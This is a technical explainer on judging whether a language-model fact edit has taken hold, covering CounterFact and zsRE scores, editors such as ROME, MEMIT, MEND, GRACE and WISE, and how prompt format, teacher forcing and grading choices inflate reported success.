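# Judging Whether a Model Edit Has Taken Hold: Standard Scores and Robustness Probes

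## What a model edit changes, and what it means for it to hold

A model edit is a small, deliberate change that gives a trained language model a new answer to one factual question without retraining it. The method that makes the change, called an *editor*, adjusts a few weights or attaches a small memory, and should leave the model's other behavior unchanged. Edits are useful because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK.

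An edited model may give the new answer when asked the same question again, but go back to the old answer when the question takes another form or follows other text. An evaluator therefore has to know what the editor changed and which claim about the result a given test can support.

### The edit as a triple

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, $(s, r, o) \to (s, r, o^*)$. The original object $o$ is the *old answer*, and its replacement $o^*$ is the *new answer*. The *edit prompt* is the exact sentence or question that the editor works on.

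The example throughout is a record about the French actress Danielle Darrieux from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 edits. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built the dataset to test their own editor in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In *counterfact tracing*, a trimmed public copy of the dataset, the record's edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the old answer is French and the new answer is English.

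Earlier benchmarks often proposed new answers that the model already scored as likely, which left little for the edit to change. Meng and colleagues therefore deliberately chose false answers that the model initially scores well below the true one. Each record also has two rewordings of the edit prompt, for the *paraphrase score*, and ten prompts about other subjects that share the old answer (here, other native speakers of French), for the *neighbourhood score*. These two and the *efficacy score*, which uses the edit prompt itself, are the field's standard scores.

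### How editors put the new answer in

Constrained fine-tuning is the simplest method. It continues training on the edit prompt $p$ alone to lower $-\log P(o^* \mid p)$, subject to $\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, so that no weight in the edited model $\theta'$ differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. When Meng and colleagues applied it to one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the new answer became more probable than the old on 99.1% of edit prompts but only 48.7% of rewordings. Without the limit, the new answer was more probable on 87.9% of rewordings, but also for most of the neighbouring subjects. Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that training on a single example overfits, with or without such a limit.

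Trained hypernetworks aim to improve the fine-tuning update before applying it. In MEND, the editor that Mitchell and colleagues propose, small auxiliary networks take in the raw gradient for a layer and put out a better weight change. This is practical because the gradient for a single training example breaks down into outer products of two vectors, so for a $d \times d$ weight matrix the networks handle about $2d$ numbers at a time instead of $d^2$. The networks are first trained on a set of sample edits, using a loss with two parts. One rewards the right answer on a *rewording* of the edit; the other penalises any shift in the model's output on an unrelated input. Unlike constrained fine-tuning, MEND is therefore trained to carry an edit over to new wordings. This training can make edits spread too far. A version that Meng and colleagues trained on CounterFact reached 97.0% on rewordings,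 but the correct answer stayed more probable than the edit's new answer on only 5.5% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects.

External-memory editors leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a codebook of hidden states (the vectors a model computes on its way to an answer) and substitutes a stored state when a query matches an entry. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tested GRACE on LLaMA-2-7B with zsRE, a question-answering dataset. After one edit, its accuracy was 0.99 on the edit prompt and 0.36 on rewordings; after 1,000 edits, these fell to 0.93 and 0.08. Their own editor, WISE, copies one weight matrix $W_v$ into a side memory $W_{v'}$ and edits the copy. For each query it computes $\lVert a\,(W_{v'} - W_v) \rVert_2$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix, to measure how differently the two matrices would respond. If the value exceeds a threshold, set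 at the smallest value among the edits themselves, the query passes through the copy. Otherwise it passes through the original matrix, and the model answers as it did before editing. WISE scored 0.98 on the edit prompt and 0.92 on rewordings after one edit, and 0.77 and 0.72 after 1,000.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes locate-then-edit as the standard family of editing methods. These methods look for the place where a model recalls a fact and change the weights there. Meng and colleagues searched with *causal tracing*. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with noise on the subject's name to disrupt recall of the answer, then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring one hidden state from the clean run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single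 middle-layer state at the subject's last token (a word or piece of a word) recovered 8.7 of those points. Their editor, ROME, rewrites one middle layer to change one fact. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spreads thousands of edits over several layers, and *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds protection for knowledge that should not change.

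### The locate-then-edit objective

These three editors treat a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The input is a vector $k$, the key, which represents the subject, and the output is a vector $m$, the value, which contains what the model has stored about that subject.

The editor first computes the key, which is the hidden state just before $W$ at the last token of "Danielle Darrieux". Next it looks for a value that would make the model say "English". It holds the weights fixed, puts a free vector $z$ in place of the model's own state at that token, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent:

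$$m = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right)$$

The $x_j$ are short random texts in front of the edit prompt. ROME adds a term that keeps the model's continuations of "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to what they were. Last comes the weight change $\Delta$, which has to send the key to the new value:

$$\Delta^* = \arg\min_\Delta \left( \sum_{i \in \text{edited}} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{kept}} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_j - m_j \rVert^2 \right)$$

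The change should map the edited subjects' keys to the new values while leaving other keys mapped to their present ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two requirements. ROME meets the first requirement exactly for its single fact. MEMIT balances the two for a whole batch of facts, layer by layer. AlphaEdit drops the second sum and allows only changes that have almost no effect on the keys of preserved knowledge. Fang and colleagues estimate these keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

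The search for $m$ minimises a loss that falls only when "English" becomes more probable after the edit prompt. This also makes "French" less probable on that prompt, since probabilities sum to one, but the loss has no term for a direct question, a true-or-false judgement or a paragraph about French cinema placed before the prompt. The random texts make the loss cover a slightly wider range of contexts, and when Meng and colleagues left them out, ROME's combined score on the standard tests fell from 89.2 to 86.1. However, these texts are only five or ten tokens long and are unrelated to the fact.

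Another reason lies in the key. These models read from left to right, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" cannot depend on any word that follows. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" produce the same key, and the edited matrix returns the same value for both. Later layers can still distinguish the two sentences, but the objective does not reward this. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which the smallest change that forces a chosen output need not involve the meaning of the input. This argument is about what the objective rewards and does not show what any particular edit has done. With ROME, the new answer was more probable than the original on 96.4% of CounterFact's rewordings in GPT-2 XL, so the edit's effect extends at least somewhat beyond the exact sentence.

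### Three claims about the result

An evaluator who reports that an edit "worked" may have any of these in mind:

- *Success on the edit prompt*: the model gives the new answer when the question comes exactly as in the edit.
- *Stability*: the model gives that answer in any reasonable context and form.
- *Displacement*: the old answer no longer competes.

An edit can succeed on its own prompt without being stable. For example, an edited model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with English, but answers French to "Which language did Danielle Darrieux grow up speaking?" This return to the old answer is *reversion*, and an edit that passes on the edit prompt but reverts elsewhere is a *superficial edit*. GRACE's scores of 0.99 and 0.36 are consistent with this. Meng and colleagues also show a case in running text. They used MEND to edit GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field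 was medicine. The edited model placed his expertise in medicine when the prompt asked about expertise, but when the prompt was about his collaborators, it generated text in which he discovered the neutron with the physicist Henri Becquerel.

How stable an edit must be depends on the meaning of "reasonable", which the evaluator should define before testing. A stable edit makes the model answer as though the new fact were true, but that doesn't always mean saying "English". "English" is the wrong continuation after "is not", and the right reply to a true-or-false question is "true". If the prompt introduces a novel in which Danielle Darrieux grows up speaking French, "French" is the correct answer to a question about the novel. Reversed questions are harder to judge because, as Meng and colleagues point out, ROME's edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark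 in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. It may be fair to want an edited model to answer reversed questions, but ROME was not designed to make that change.

A *robustness probe* is a test prompt that checks stability by keeping the edited fact and changing the context, the form of the question or the pressure on the model. Passing every probe does not establish displacement. Suppose that on every probe the model gives English a probability of 0.5, French 0.4 and Italian 0.01. An evaluator who takes the most probable answer will get English every time, but one who samples answers at those probabilities will get French four times in ten. A context only slightly more favourable to French would make it the most probable answer.

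A count of wins can hide such a margin, as published results for ROME on GPT-2 XL show. Meng and colleagues report both the share of prompts on which the new answer is more probable than the old and the average gap in probability between them. From the edit prompt to its rewordings, the share falls only from 100% to 96.4%, while the gap shrinks from 97.9 points to 62.7. The new answer's lead is therefore less secure than the count suggests. The smaller gap does not prove that the old answer gained, because some of the lost probability may have gone to other words.

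The old fact certainly remains in the model after an edit with WISE or GRACE, because both keep the original weights. For locate-then-edit methods, the evidence that it remains is indirect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, and compared where causal tracing located each fact with how well ROME could edit it at various layers. The two were essentially unrelated. At ROME's usual layer the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and across layers the tracing result explained 0.1% of the variance in edit success once the choice of layer was known. An edit can thus succeed at a layer that does not seem to hold the fact. The study did not test whether the original fact survives, but its result undercuts the assumption that an editor finds the old entry and overwrites it. The editor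 may instead write a stronger entry somewhere else.

Displacement is also hard to define. Requiring French to be no more probable than Italian or Dutch after the edit would be too strict, because the edit leaves other facts about Darrieux's life as a French actress unchanged, and those make French more likely whatever her mother tongue. A fairer comparison is with the probability the model gives "French" for a similar unedited fact, such as the mother tongue of an actress who grew up speaking English and made her career in France. Even full displacement would not guarantee stability, since a model that no longer answers French may still answer Spanish, or nonsense, when the question changes form.

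Multi-hop tests such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits also require the model to draw consequences from the new fact, by asking about other facts that ought to change with it. For Darrieux, such a test might ask "In which country did Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue originate?", and the model would have to get from her to English and from English to England. If it answers France but still says English whenever it is asked about her language directly, the edited fact is stable and the model has failed to combine it with another. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which edited models often fail multi-hop questions, and they kept their own tests to single facts so that weak multi-step reasoning would not be mistaken for a weak edit. An evaluator who wants to use multi-hop questions should first ask the unedited model similar questions about facts it already knows, to see how often it can make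 the second step at all.

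## Computing the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores

Most published claims that an edit worked rest on three percentages, which researchers compute on either the CounterFact or the zsRE dataset. The percentages have similar names on both datasets but come from different tests. An efficacy score of 50 on zsRE means that half the edits took hold, at least on their own prompts, but on CounterFact a ruined model that no longer responds to its prompt also scores about 50.

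### What a CounterFact record contains

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation. One template for the sport an athlete plays is "{} plays the sport of", where {} stands for the athlete's name. For each record, they picked one template as the edit prompt and took the new answer from other subjects' answers for the same relation, so a city is always replaced with another city.

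The two rewordings are other templates for the same relation, filled with the same subject. To find neighbours, Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects that share the old answer. They chose close neighbours over random facts because an edit is more likely to also affect subjects that the model represents similarly.

One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one paraphrase is "Gazi University is headquartered in". The neighbourhood prompts ask about other Ankara institutions, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society.

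Some paraphrases also begin with an unrelated sentence. In a record that changes the American football player Percy Snow from linebacker to goaltender, one paraphrase reads "It is found in the Indomalayan realm. Percy Snow plays in the position of". Hase and colleagues explain that this is intentional, because the extra text should not affect the answer. But the paraphrase score therefore combines the effects of new wording and irrelevant context, and one cannot tell from a low score which of the two caused the failures.

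### What a zsRE record contains

zsRE began as a dataset for a different task. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, wanted to train models to pull facts out of text. They showed crowd workers four sentences at a time, with the subject masked and the answer underlined, and asked for questions that would fit all four. Other workers then tried to answer the questions. The 1,192 templates that survived cover 120 relations, and filling them with subjects from Wikipedia gave over 30 million examples. Each example included a sentence for the model to read. Editing researchers use only the question and the answer, so the model has to answer from memory.

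*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) was the first work to use zsRE for editing. Only 30% of the data came with rewordings, so its authors made their own by machine-translating each question into German and back, which gave 25 candidates per question. They then discarded every candidate that the unedited model answered differently from the original question. This filter removes bad translations, but it also removes good rewordings that the model answered differently before the edit, and an edit seems most likely to fail on those.

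Meng and colleagues print a sample record with the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer 1958. The reworded question, "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", is clumsy in the way round-trip translations often are. The edit should not affect the model's answer to the third question, "When did the wave hill walk off end".

Accounts differ on where this unrelated question comes from. Meng and colleagues say that Mitchell and colleagues added it by sampling a random element of the dataset. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, say it comes from Natural Questions, a collection of queries people typed into Google. The question's missing punctuation fits the second account. Either way, the question has nothing to do with the edited fact, so it is a much weaker check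 than CounterFact's neighbours.

The new answers in zsRE are true, unlike those in CounterFact, so an unedited model may already give some of them. The edits for those answers pass before the editor has changed anything.

### Two tests of success

Write $P'$ for a probability under the edited model. Record $i$ has an edit prompt $p_i$, a set of rewordings $R_i$ and a set of neighbourhood prompts $N_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. On CounterFact, the three scores compare the new answer with the old one:

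$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(o_i^* \mid p_i) > P'(o_i \mid p_i)\big]$$

$$\text{Paraphrase} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p \in R_i}\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(o_i^* \mid p) > P'(o_i \mid p)\big]$$

$$\text{Neighbourhood} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_{p \in N_i}\,\mathbf{1}\big[P'(o_i \mid p) > P'(o_i^* \mid p)\big]$$

The inequality turns round in the last line because the old answer is still correct for the neighbours.

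On zsRE, the answer has to be the model's top prediction:

$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbf{1}\Big[o_i^* = \arg\max_x P'(x \mid p_i)\Big]$$

Here $x$ ranges over everything the model could produce next. The paraphrase score applies the same test to the rewordings. The neighbourhood score, which papers usually call specificity or locality, applies it to the unrelated question and its correct answer. The formula doesn't specify how to score an answer of several tokens. A common solution is teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens and makes the test easier than it looks.

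If "English" is the most probable continuation, it is also more probable than "French", but the reverse is not always true. A pairwise score is therefore never lower than a top-prediction score on the same prompts.

The following probabilities for one edit are invented, as are the two rewordings.

| Prompt | "English" | "French" | Top prediction | Pairwise test | Top-prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
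| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | 0.03 | 0.02 | "the" (0.30) | pass | fail |
| Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of | 0.40 | 0.15 | "English" | pass | pass |
| The first language of Danielle Darrieux was | 0.04 | 0.09 | "the" (0.25) | fail | fail |

The edit passes the pairwise test on its own prompt because "English", at 0.03, is more probable than "French", at 0.02. A model that always outputs its most probable token would still write "the", and one that samples at these probabilities would write "English" about once in 33 attempts. If "French" also remains more probable than "English" on eight of the ten neighbourhood prompts, the record contributes 1 to efficacy, 0.5 to paraphrase and 0.8 to neighbourhood. Its efficacy would be 0 under the top-prediction test, because the most probable token is "the" rather than "English".

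The stricter test can also be wrong. If the model predicts "the" and then completes the phrase as "the English language", a reader would accept the answer, but the top-prediction test will already have counted "the" as a failure.

### Combining the scores

Papers often add a single overall score, the harmonic mean of the other three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Efficacy}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{Paraphrase}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{Neighbourhood}}}$$

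For scores of 98, 90 and 75, the denominator is 0.01020 + 0.01111 + 0.01333 = 0.03465, and $S$ is 86.6, close to the ordinary average of 87.7. The two averages differ much more when one score is very low. The version of the MEND editor that Meng and colleagues trained on CounterFact scored 100.0, 97.0 and 5.5. The ordinary average of these scores is 67.5, but the harmonic mean in their results is 14.9, which better describes an editor that damages nearly every neighbouring fact.

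Harmonic means from the two datasets are not comparable. The unedited GPT-J answers only 27.0% of zsRE's unrelated questions correctly, according to the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues. A perfect editor that left those answers unchanged would score 100, 100 and 27.0, for a harmonic mean of 52.6. After 10,000 zsRE edits, MEMIT scored 96.7, 89.7 and 26.6, for a harmonic mean of about 51. That is close to the most any editor could reach without improving the model's answers to unrelated questions.

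CounterFact also has prompts for generating longer text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by". Researchers compute two more measures from the model's output. Fluency is the entropy of the two-word and three-word sequences in the text, which falls when the model repeats itself. Consistency is how similar the text's vocabulary is to that of Wikipedia articles related to the new answer.

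The entropy-based fluency score is a coarse measure. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare text from GPT-2 XL after ROME edits with text after constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers tended to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent, although the two had nearly the same entropy scores (621.9 and 621.4).

### Published scores, from 2022 to 2026

The table gives the CounterFact results from the papers in which Meng and colleagues introduced ROME and MEMIT. The rows for GPT-2 XL and for single edits in GPT-J come from the ROME paper, and the others come from the MEMIT paper.

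| Model | Number of edits | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | 0 | none | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-J | 1 | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
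| GPT-J | 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 10,000 | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |

The rows without an editor give the baseline for each score. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already assigns a higher probability to the false answer on 22.2% of edit prompts, so those records would pass without an edit. On the neighbourhood prompts, it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer only 78.1% of the time. ROME's 75.4 is thus a loss of 2.7 points, and most of its shortfall from 100 was present before the edit. An evaluator can exclude records that pass without an edit by testing only facts that the model gets right beforehand, as Hase and colleagues did when they selected their 652 facts.

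Model-editing papers from 2026 still use these formulas. Zhang and colleagues give both sets, "in line with prior work", to evaluate REVIVE, an add-on that filters an editor's weight changes to protect the model's general abilities. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, another method for protecting those abilities, report an efficacy score of 0.961 and a paraphrase score of 0.831 for the open model OLMo-2 after 2,000 MEMIT edits with the usual Wikipedia statistics. They also summarise edit quality with a harmonic mean. *MetaKE* (2026) follows the standard zsRE procedure and calls the dataset particularly suitable for evaluating paraphrase robustness, which is generous given that the test is built on back-translated questions.

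Zhang and colleagues keep the standard evaluation partly by choice. They acknowledge recent criticism of it, including from Liu and colleagues, but leave the newer measures for later research.

Papers can use the same name for a score but misprint its formula. Zhang and colleagues print a CounterFact neighbourhood formula that gives the model a higher score for preferring the *new* answer on neighbouring subjects. That formula would give the unedited GPT-2 XL a score of about 22, but their results list 78.32. Their zsRE formula compares the model's answers to the unrelated question before and after the edit, so an unedited model should score 100, but their results list 24.20. Both reported numbers match those in the ROME paper, which suggests that the scores were computed with the original definitions and the errors are only in the printed formulas. Checking the unedited model's scores is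 a quick way to tell which definition a paper used.

### What the scores miss by construction

**Efficacy tests the model on the edit prompt.** The editing method has already optimised the model on this exact sentence, so the score mostly shows whether the optimisation succeeded. A lookup table that stored the sentence and its new answer would score 100. In one experiment, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the attention weights of GPT-2 XL, which carry information from one word to another, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model wrote that the tower is located in Rome, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it described the tower as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit of the same fact, the model answered that the tower is the symbol of Rome. The efficacy test alone would not distinguish these two edits.

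As Hase and colleagues note, CounterFact's paraphrases always keep the subject's exact wording. In an example from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), the edit moves the soprano Selma Kurz's workplace from Vienna to London, and the paraphrase rewords only the relation, changing "Selma Kurz was employed in" to "Selma Kurz took up work in".

CounterFact's rewordings favour locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT, because their key depends on the subject's name. A prompt that called Darrieux by her surname alone, or described her as the star of a particular film, could produce a quite different key, but no CounterFact rewording does this. Some rewordings begin with an unrelated sentence, which can shift the key a little, but that sentence resembles the random texts that ROME already uses when it optimises an edit.

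The paraphrase score is still informative, since an editor can do well on edit prompts and badly on rewordings, as constrained fine-tuning did. A high score is good evidence that an edit holds when the relation is reworded, but weak evidence that it holds when the subject is referred to in another way.

**A pairwise comparison ignores every other token.** The edit in the invented example above passed with a probability of only 0.03 for the new answer, against 0.02 for the old one. Published results suggest that such narrow margins are common for some editors. KE, the editor from *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, made the new answer more probable than the old one on 75.4% of CounterFact rewordings in GPT-2 XL, but its average lead was only 14.6 percentage points. ROME's average lead was about four times as large, so the pairwise test inflates its score much less.

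The comparison is most misleading when editing has ruined the model. If the model's output no longer depends on the prompt, it ranks "English" and "French" in the same order whether the prompt is about Darrieux or one of her neighbours. If "English" is ahead, the record passes the efficacy test and fails every neighbourhood test. If "French" is ahead, the reverse happens. Each record therefore adds to only one of the two scores, so they sum to 100. If neither answer has a general advantage, both scores will be near 50.

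This is very close to what researchers observe. ROME's efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores after 10,000 edits were 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2. Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 3,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, one after another, and its scores on CounterFact were 50.54, 50.50 and 49.46. The efficacy and neighbourhood scores add up to exactly 100. On zsRE, where the right answer has to be more probable than every alternative, the corresponding scores were 0.05, 0.05 and 1.41. A reader who saw only the CounterFact scores might conclude that half of the MEMIT edits had lasted.

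A model that can no longer write usable text can also score far above 50. After 10,000 edits, fine-tuning with weight decay reached 99.4 for efficacy, meaning that the new answer was more probable than the old on almost every edit prompt. But the model's fluency fell from 622.4 to 293.9, which Meng and colleagues describe as complete generation failure.

Hase and colleagues proposed an early alternative in 2023 that measures how far the probability of the new answer moved. With $P$ for the unedited model, their rewrite score for a prompt $p$ is

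$$\frac{P'(o^* \mid p) - P(o^* \mid p)}{1 - P(o^* \mid p)}$$

This is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. Their paraphrase score applies the same formula to the rewordings. For a prompt $q$ about a neighbour, they use

$$1 - \frac{\lvert P'(o^* \mid q) - P(o^* \mid q)\rvert}{0.5 + \lvert P(o^* \mid q) - 0.5\rvert}$$

The denominator is the furthest the probability could have moved in either direction, so a score of 1 means no change and 0 means the greatest possible change.

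If "English" had a probability of 0.002 before the invented edit, its rewrite score would be (0.03 − 0.002) / (1 − 0.002), or about 0.028, even though the same edit counts as a full success under the pairwise test. On this stricter measure, ROME averaged 99% in GPT-J at its usual layer. Its high efficacy for single edits therefore does not depend on cases where the new answer is only slightly more probable than the old one.

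The normalized scores also have a gap, because none of them includes the probability of the old answer. If the probability of "English" rises from almost zero to 0.45 on a reworded prompt while that of "French" stays at 0.50, the score is about 0.45, but "French" is still the more probable answer. An evaluator who records both probabilities for every prompt can compute the pairwise and normalized scores and see where they disagree.

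The three scores don't test whether the model can avoid giving the new answer for the edited subject. On the edit prompt and its rewordings, a higher probability for "English" never lowers the scores. The neighbourhood prompts penalise "English" as a wrong answer, but they are all about other people. Suppose an edit makes the model say "English" after any sentence about Danielle Darrieux, including "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" and "Danielle Darrieux was born in the city of". That edit could get full marks on all three scores.

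The longer generated texts sometimes reveal this kind of excess. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call such changes essence drift and say they are easier to notice by reading than to detect with a score. They may even raise the consistency score, since a text about Microsoft Office shares much of its vocabulary with articles about Microsoft products. To detect the problem reliably, an evaluator has to add prompts about the edited subject for which the new answer would be wrong.

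## Decoding and grading the answer

The standard formulas do not specify what text surrounds the question, whether the model writes its answer unaided, where the answer ends, or who judges whether it is right. Changing these details can move the same edited model's score from near 100% to under 50%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the settings that editing researchers usually choose with those of ordinary question-answering tests, and found that the usual settings strongly favour the editing methods.

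### QAEdit and the 38.5% headline

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from the public collections Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. One record has the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the new answer "Horacio Coppola". The researchers used GPT-4 to identify the subject of each question, which editors such as ROME need, and to write a rewording ("Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"). Each record also has an unrelated question from zsRE. The new answers are true, and the researchers test only questions that the unedited model got wrong, so every edit is meant to correct a mistake.

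They first made single edits, each in a fresh copy of Llama-2-7b-chat. Six editors answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, while the usual evaluation gives about 96%. The 38.5% combines very different results:

| Editor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% |
| ROME | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% |
| WISE | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 1.2% |

FT-M is a form of fine-tuning whose loss covers every token of the new answer. Leaving out GRACE alone would raise the average to 45.9%, so the average depends heavily on which editors the study included. Every editor's score still drops sharply, even that of FT-M, which scored 100% under the usual evaluation.

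Most of this difference comes from how Yang and colleagues obtained and graded the answers, and little of it from harder questions. When they changed only the evaluation, the average across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

### Four choices

*Editing evaluation*, as Yang and colleagues call the usual practice, and *real-world evaluation*, their alternative, differ in four ways:

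- **Prompt.** Editing evaluation gives the model the bare question. Real-world evaluation puts "Please answer the question:" in front and lays the text out as a question with a space for the answer.
- **Generation.** Editing evaluation uses teacher forcing. Real-world evaluation uses free generation, in which the model continues from its own earlier tokens.
- **Length.** Editing evaluation cuts the output at the length of the right answer. Real-world evaluation lets it run to a stop marker, such as a full stop, a line break or the model's own end-of-text marker.
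- **Grading.** Editing evaluation counts the share of tokens that match the right answer. Real-world evaluation asks a second language model, the judge, whether the answer is correct.

To separate these effects, Yang and colleagues ran a controlled study with Llama-3-8b on 3,000 random QAEdit questions. Token matching requires an output as long as the right answer, so they switched to the judge before lifting the length limit. The table gives the efficacy scores.

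| Prompt | Generation and length | Grading | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Teacher forcing | Token match | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Bare | Free, cut to length | Token match | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| Bare | Free, cut to length | Judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Bare | Free, natural stop | Judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
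| Instructed | Teacher forcing | Token match | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Instructed | Free, cut to length | Token match | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Instructed | Free, cut to length | Judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Instructed | Free, natural stop | Judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

With a bare prompt, ROME's score drops 1.8 points when the model writes its own answer, another 1.3 when a judge grades it, and 47.6 when the output runs to a natural stop. With the instruction, the corresponding drops are 7.9, 6.8 and 22.7 points.

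The table is more reliable for the size of each step than for any editor's exact score. In the main experiment, on 10,467 questions, ROME scored 0.691 on the same model, apparently with the settings of the last row. Using a random sample of 3,000 questions should not change the score by 13.5 points, so something else in the set-up probably changed too.

Under teacher forcing, adding the instruction alone lowers ROME's score by 5.5 points but GRACE's by 58.6. The extra words probably move the model's hidden state too far from the entry in GRACE's codebook, so the model reverts to answering from its original weights. Yang and colleagues note that such instructions usually help the unedited Llama-3-8b, so a general problem with the format is an unlikely cause.

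### How teacher forcing rewards a wrong answer

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads off its prediction for each answer token. This is faster than free generation, which needs a separate step for every token, but each prediction is based on the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones.

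For an answer of $m$ tokens, the usual score is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{Match}(p, o^*) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_x P'(x \mid p, o^*_{<t}) = o^*_t\Big]$$

Here $o^*_t$ is the $t$-th token of the new answer and $o^*_{<t}$ is everything before it. For example, the answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. This example treats each word as one token, and the predictions below are invented.

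| Text after the question | Model's prediction | Correct token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Albert | Wilhelm | no |
| Wilhelm | Conrad | Conrad | yes |
| Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen | yes |

The edit has failed, since the model would begin its answer with "Albert" and probably continue with "Einstein". Teacher forcing still gives the edit a score of two thirds, because the model predicts the other two tokens correctly when given the start of Röntgen's name. It may well have been able to do that before the edit.

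The error comes from combining teacher forcing with partial credit. If the model predicts *every* token correctly under teacher forcing, it will also write the whole answer correctly when it generates freely and always chooses its most probable token, because each correct token leaves it with the same text as under teacher forcing. An evaluator who gives a point only when all the tokens match will therefore get the same result from both methods, as long as the free output is cut at the same length. This does not hold if the model samples its tokens, because it may pick a less probable one.

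Teacher forcing should therefore distort scores little when edits are almost always complete, and more when many are partly wrong. The results in the table are consistent with this. With bare prompts, switching to free generation doesn't lower FT-M's score but lowers WISE's by 14.3 points. With instructed prompts, GRACE falls from 0.412 to 0.036, so nearly all of its apparent success came from continuing answers that the model would not have started itself.

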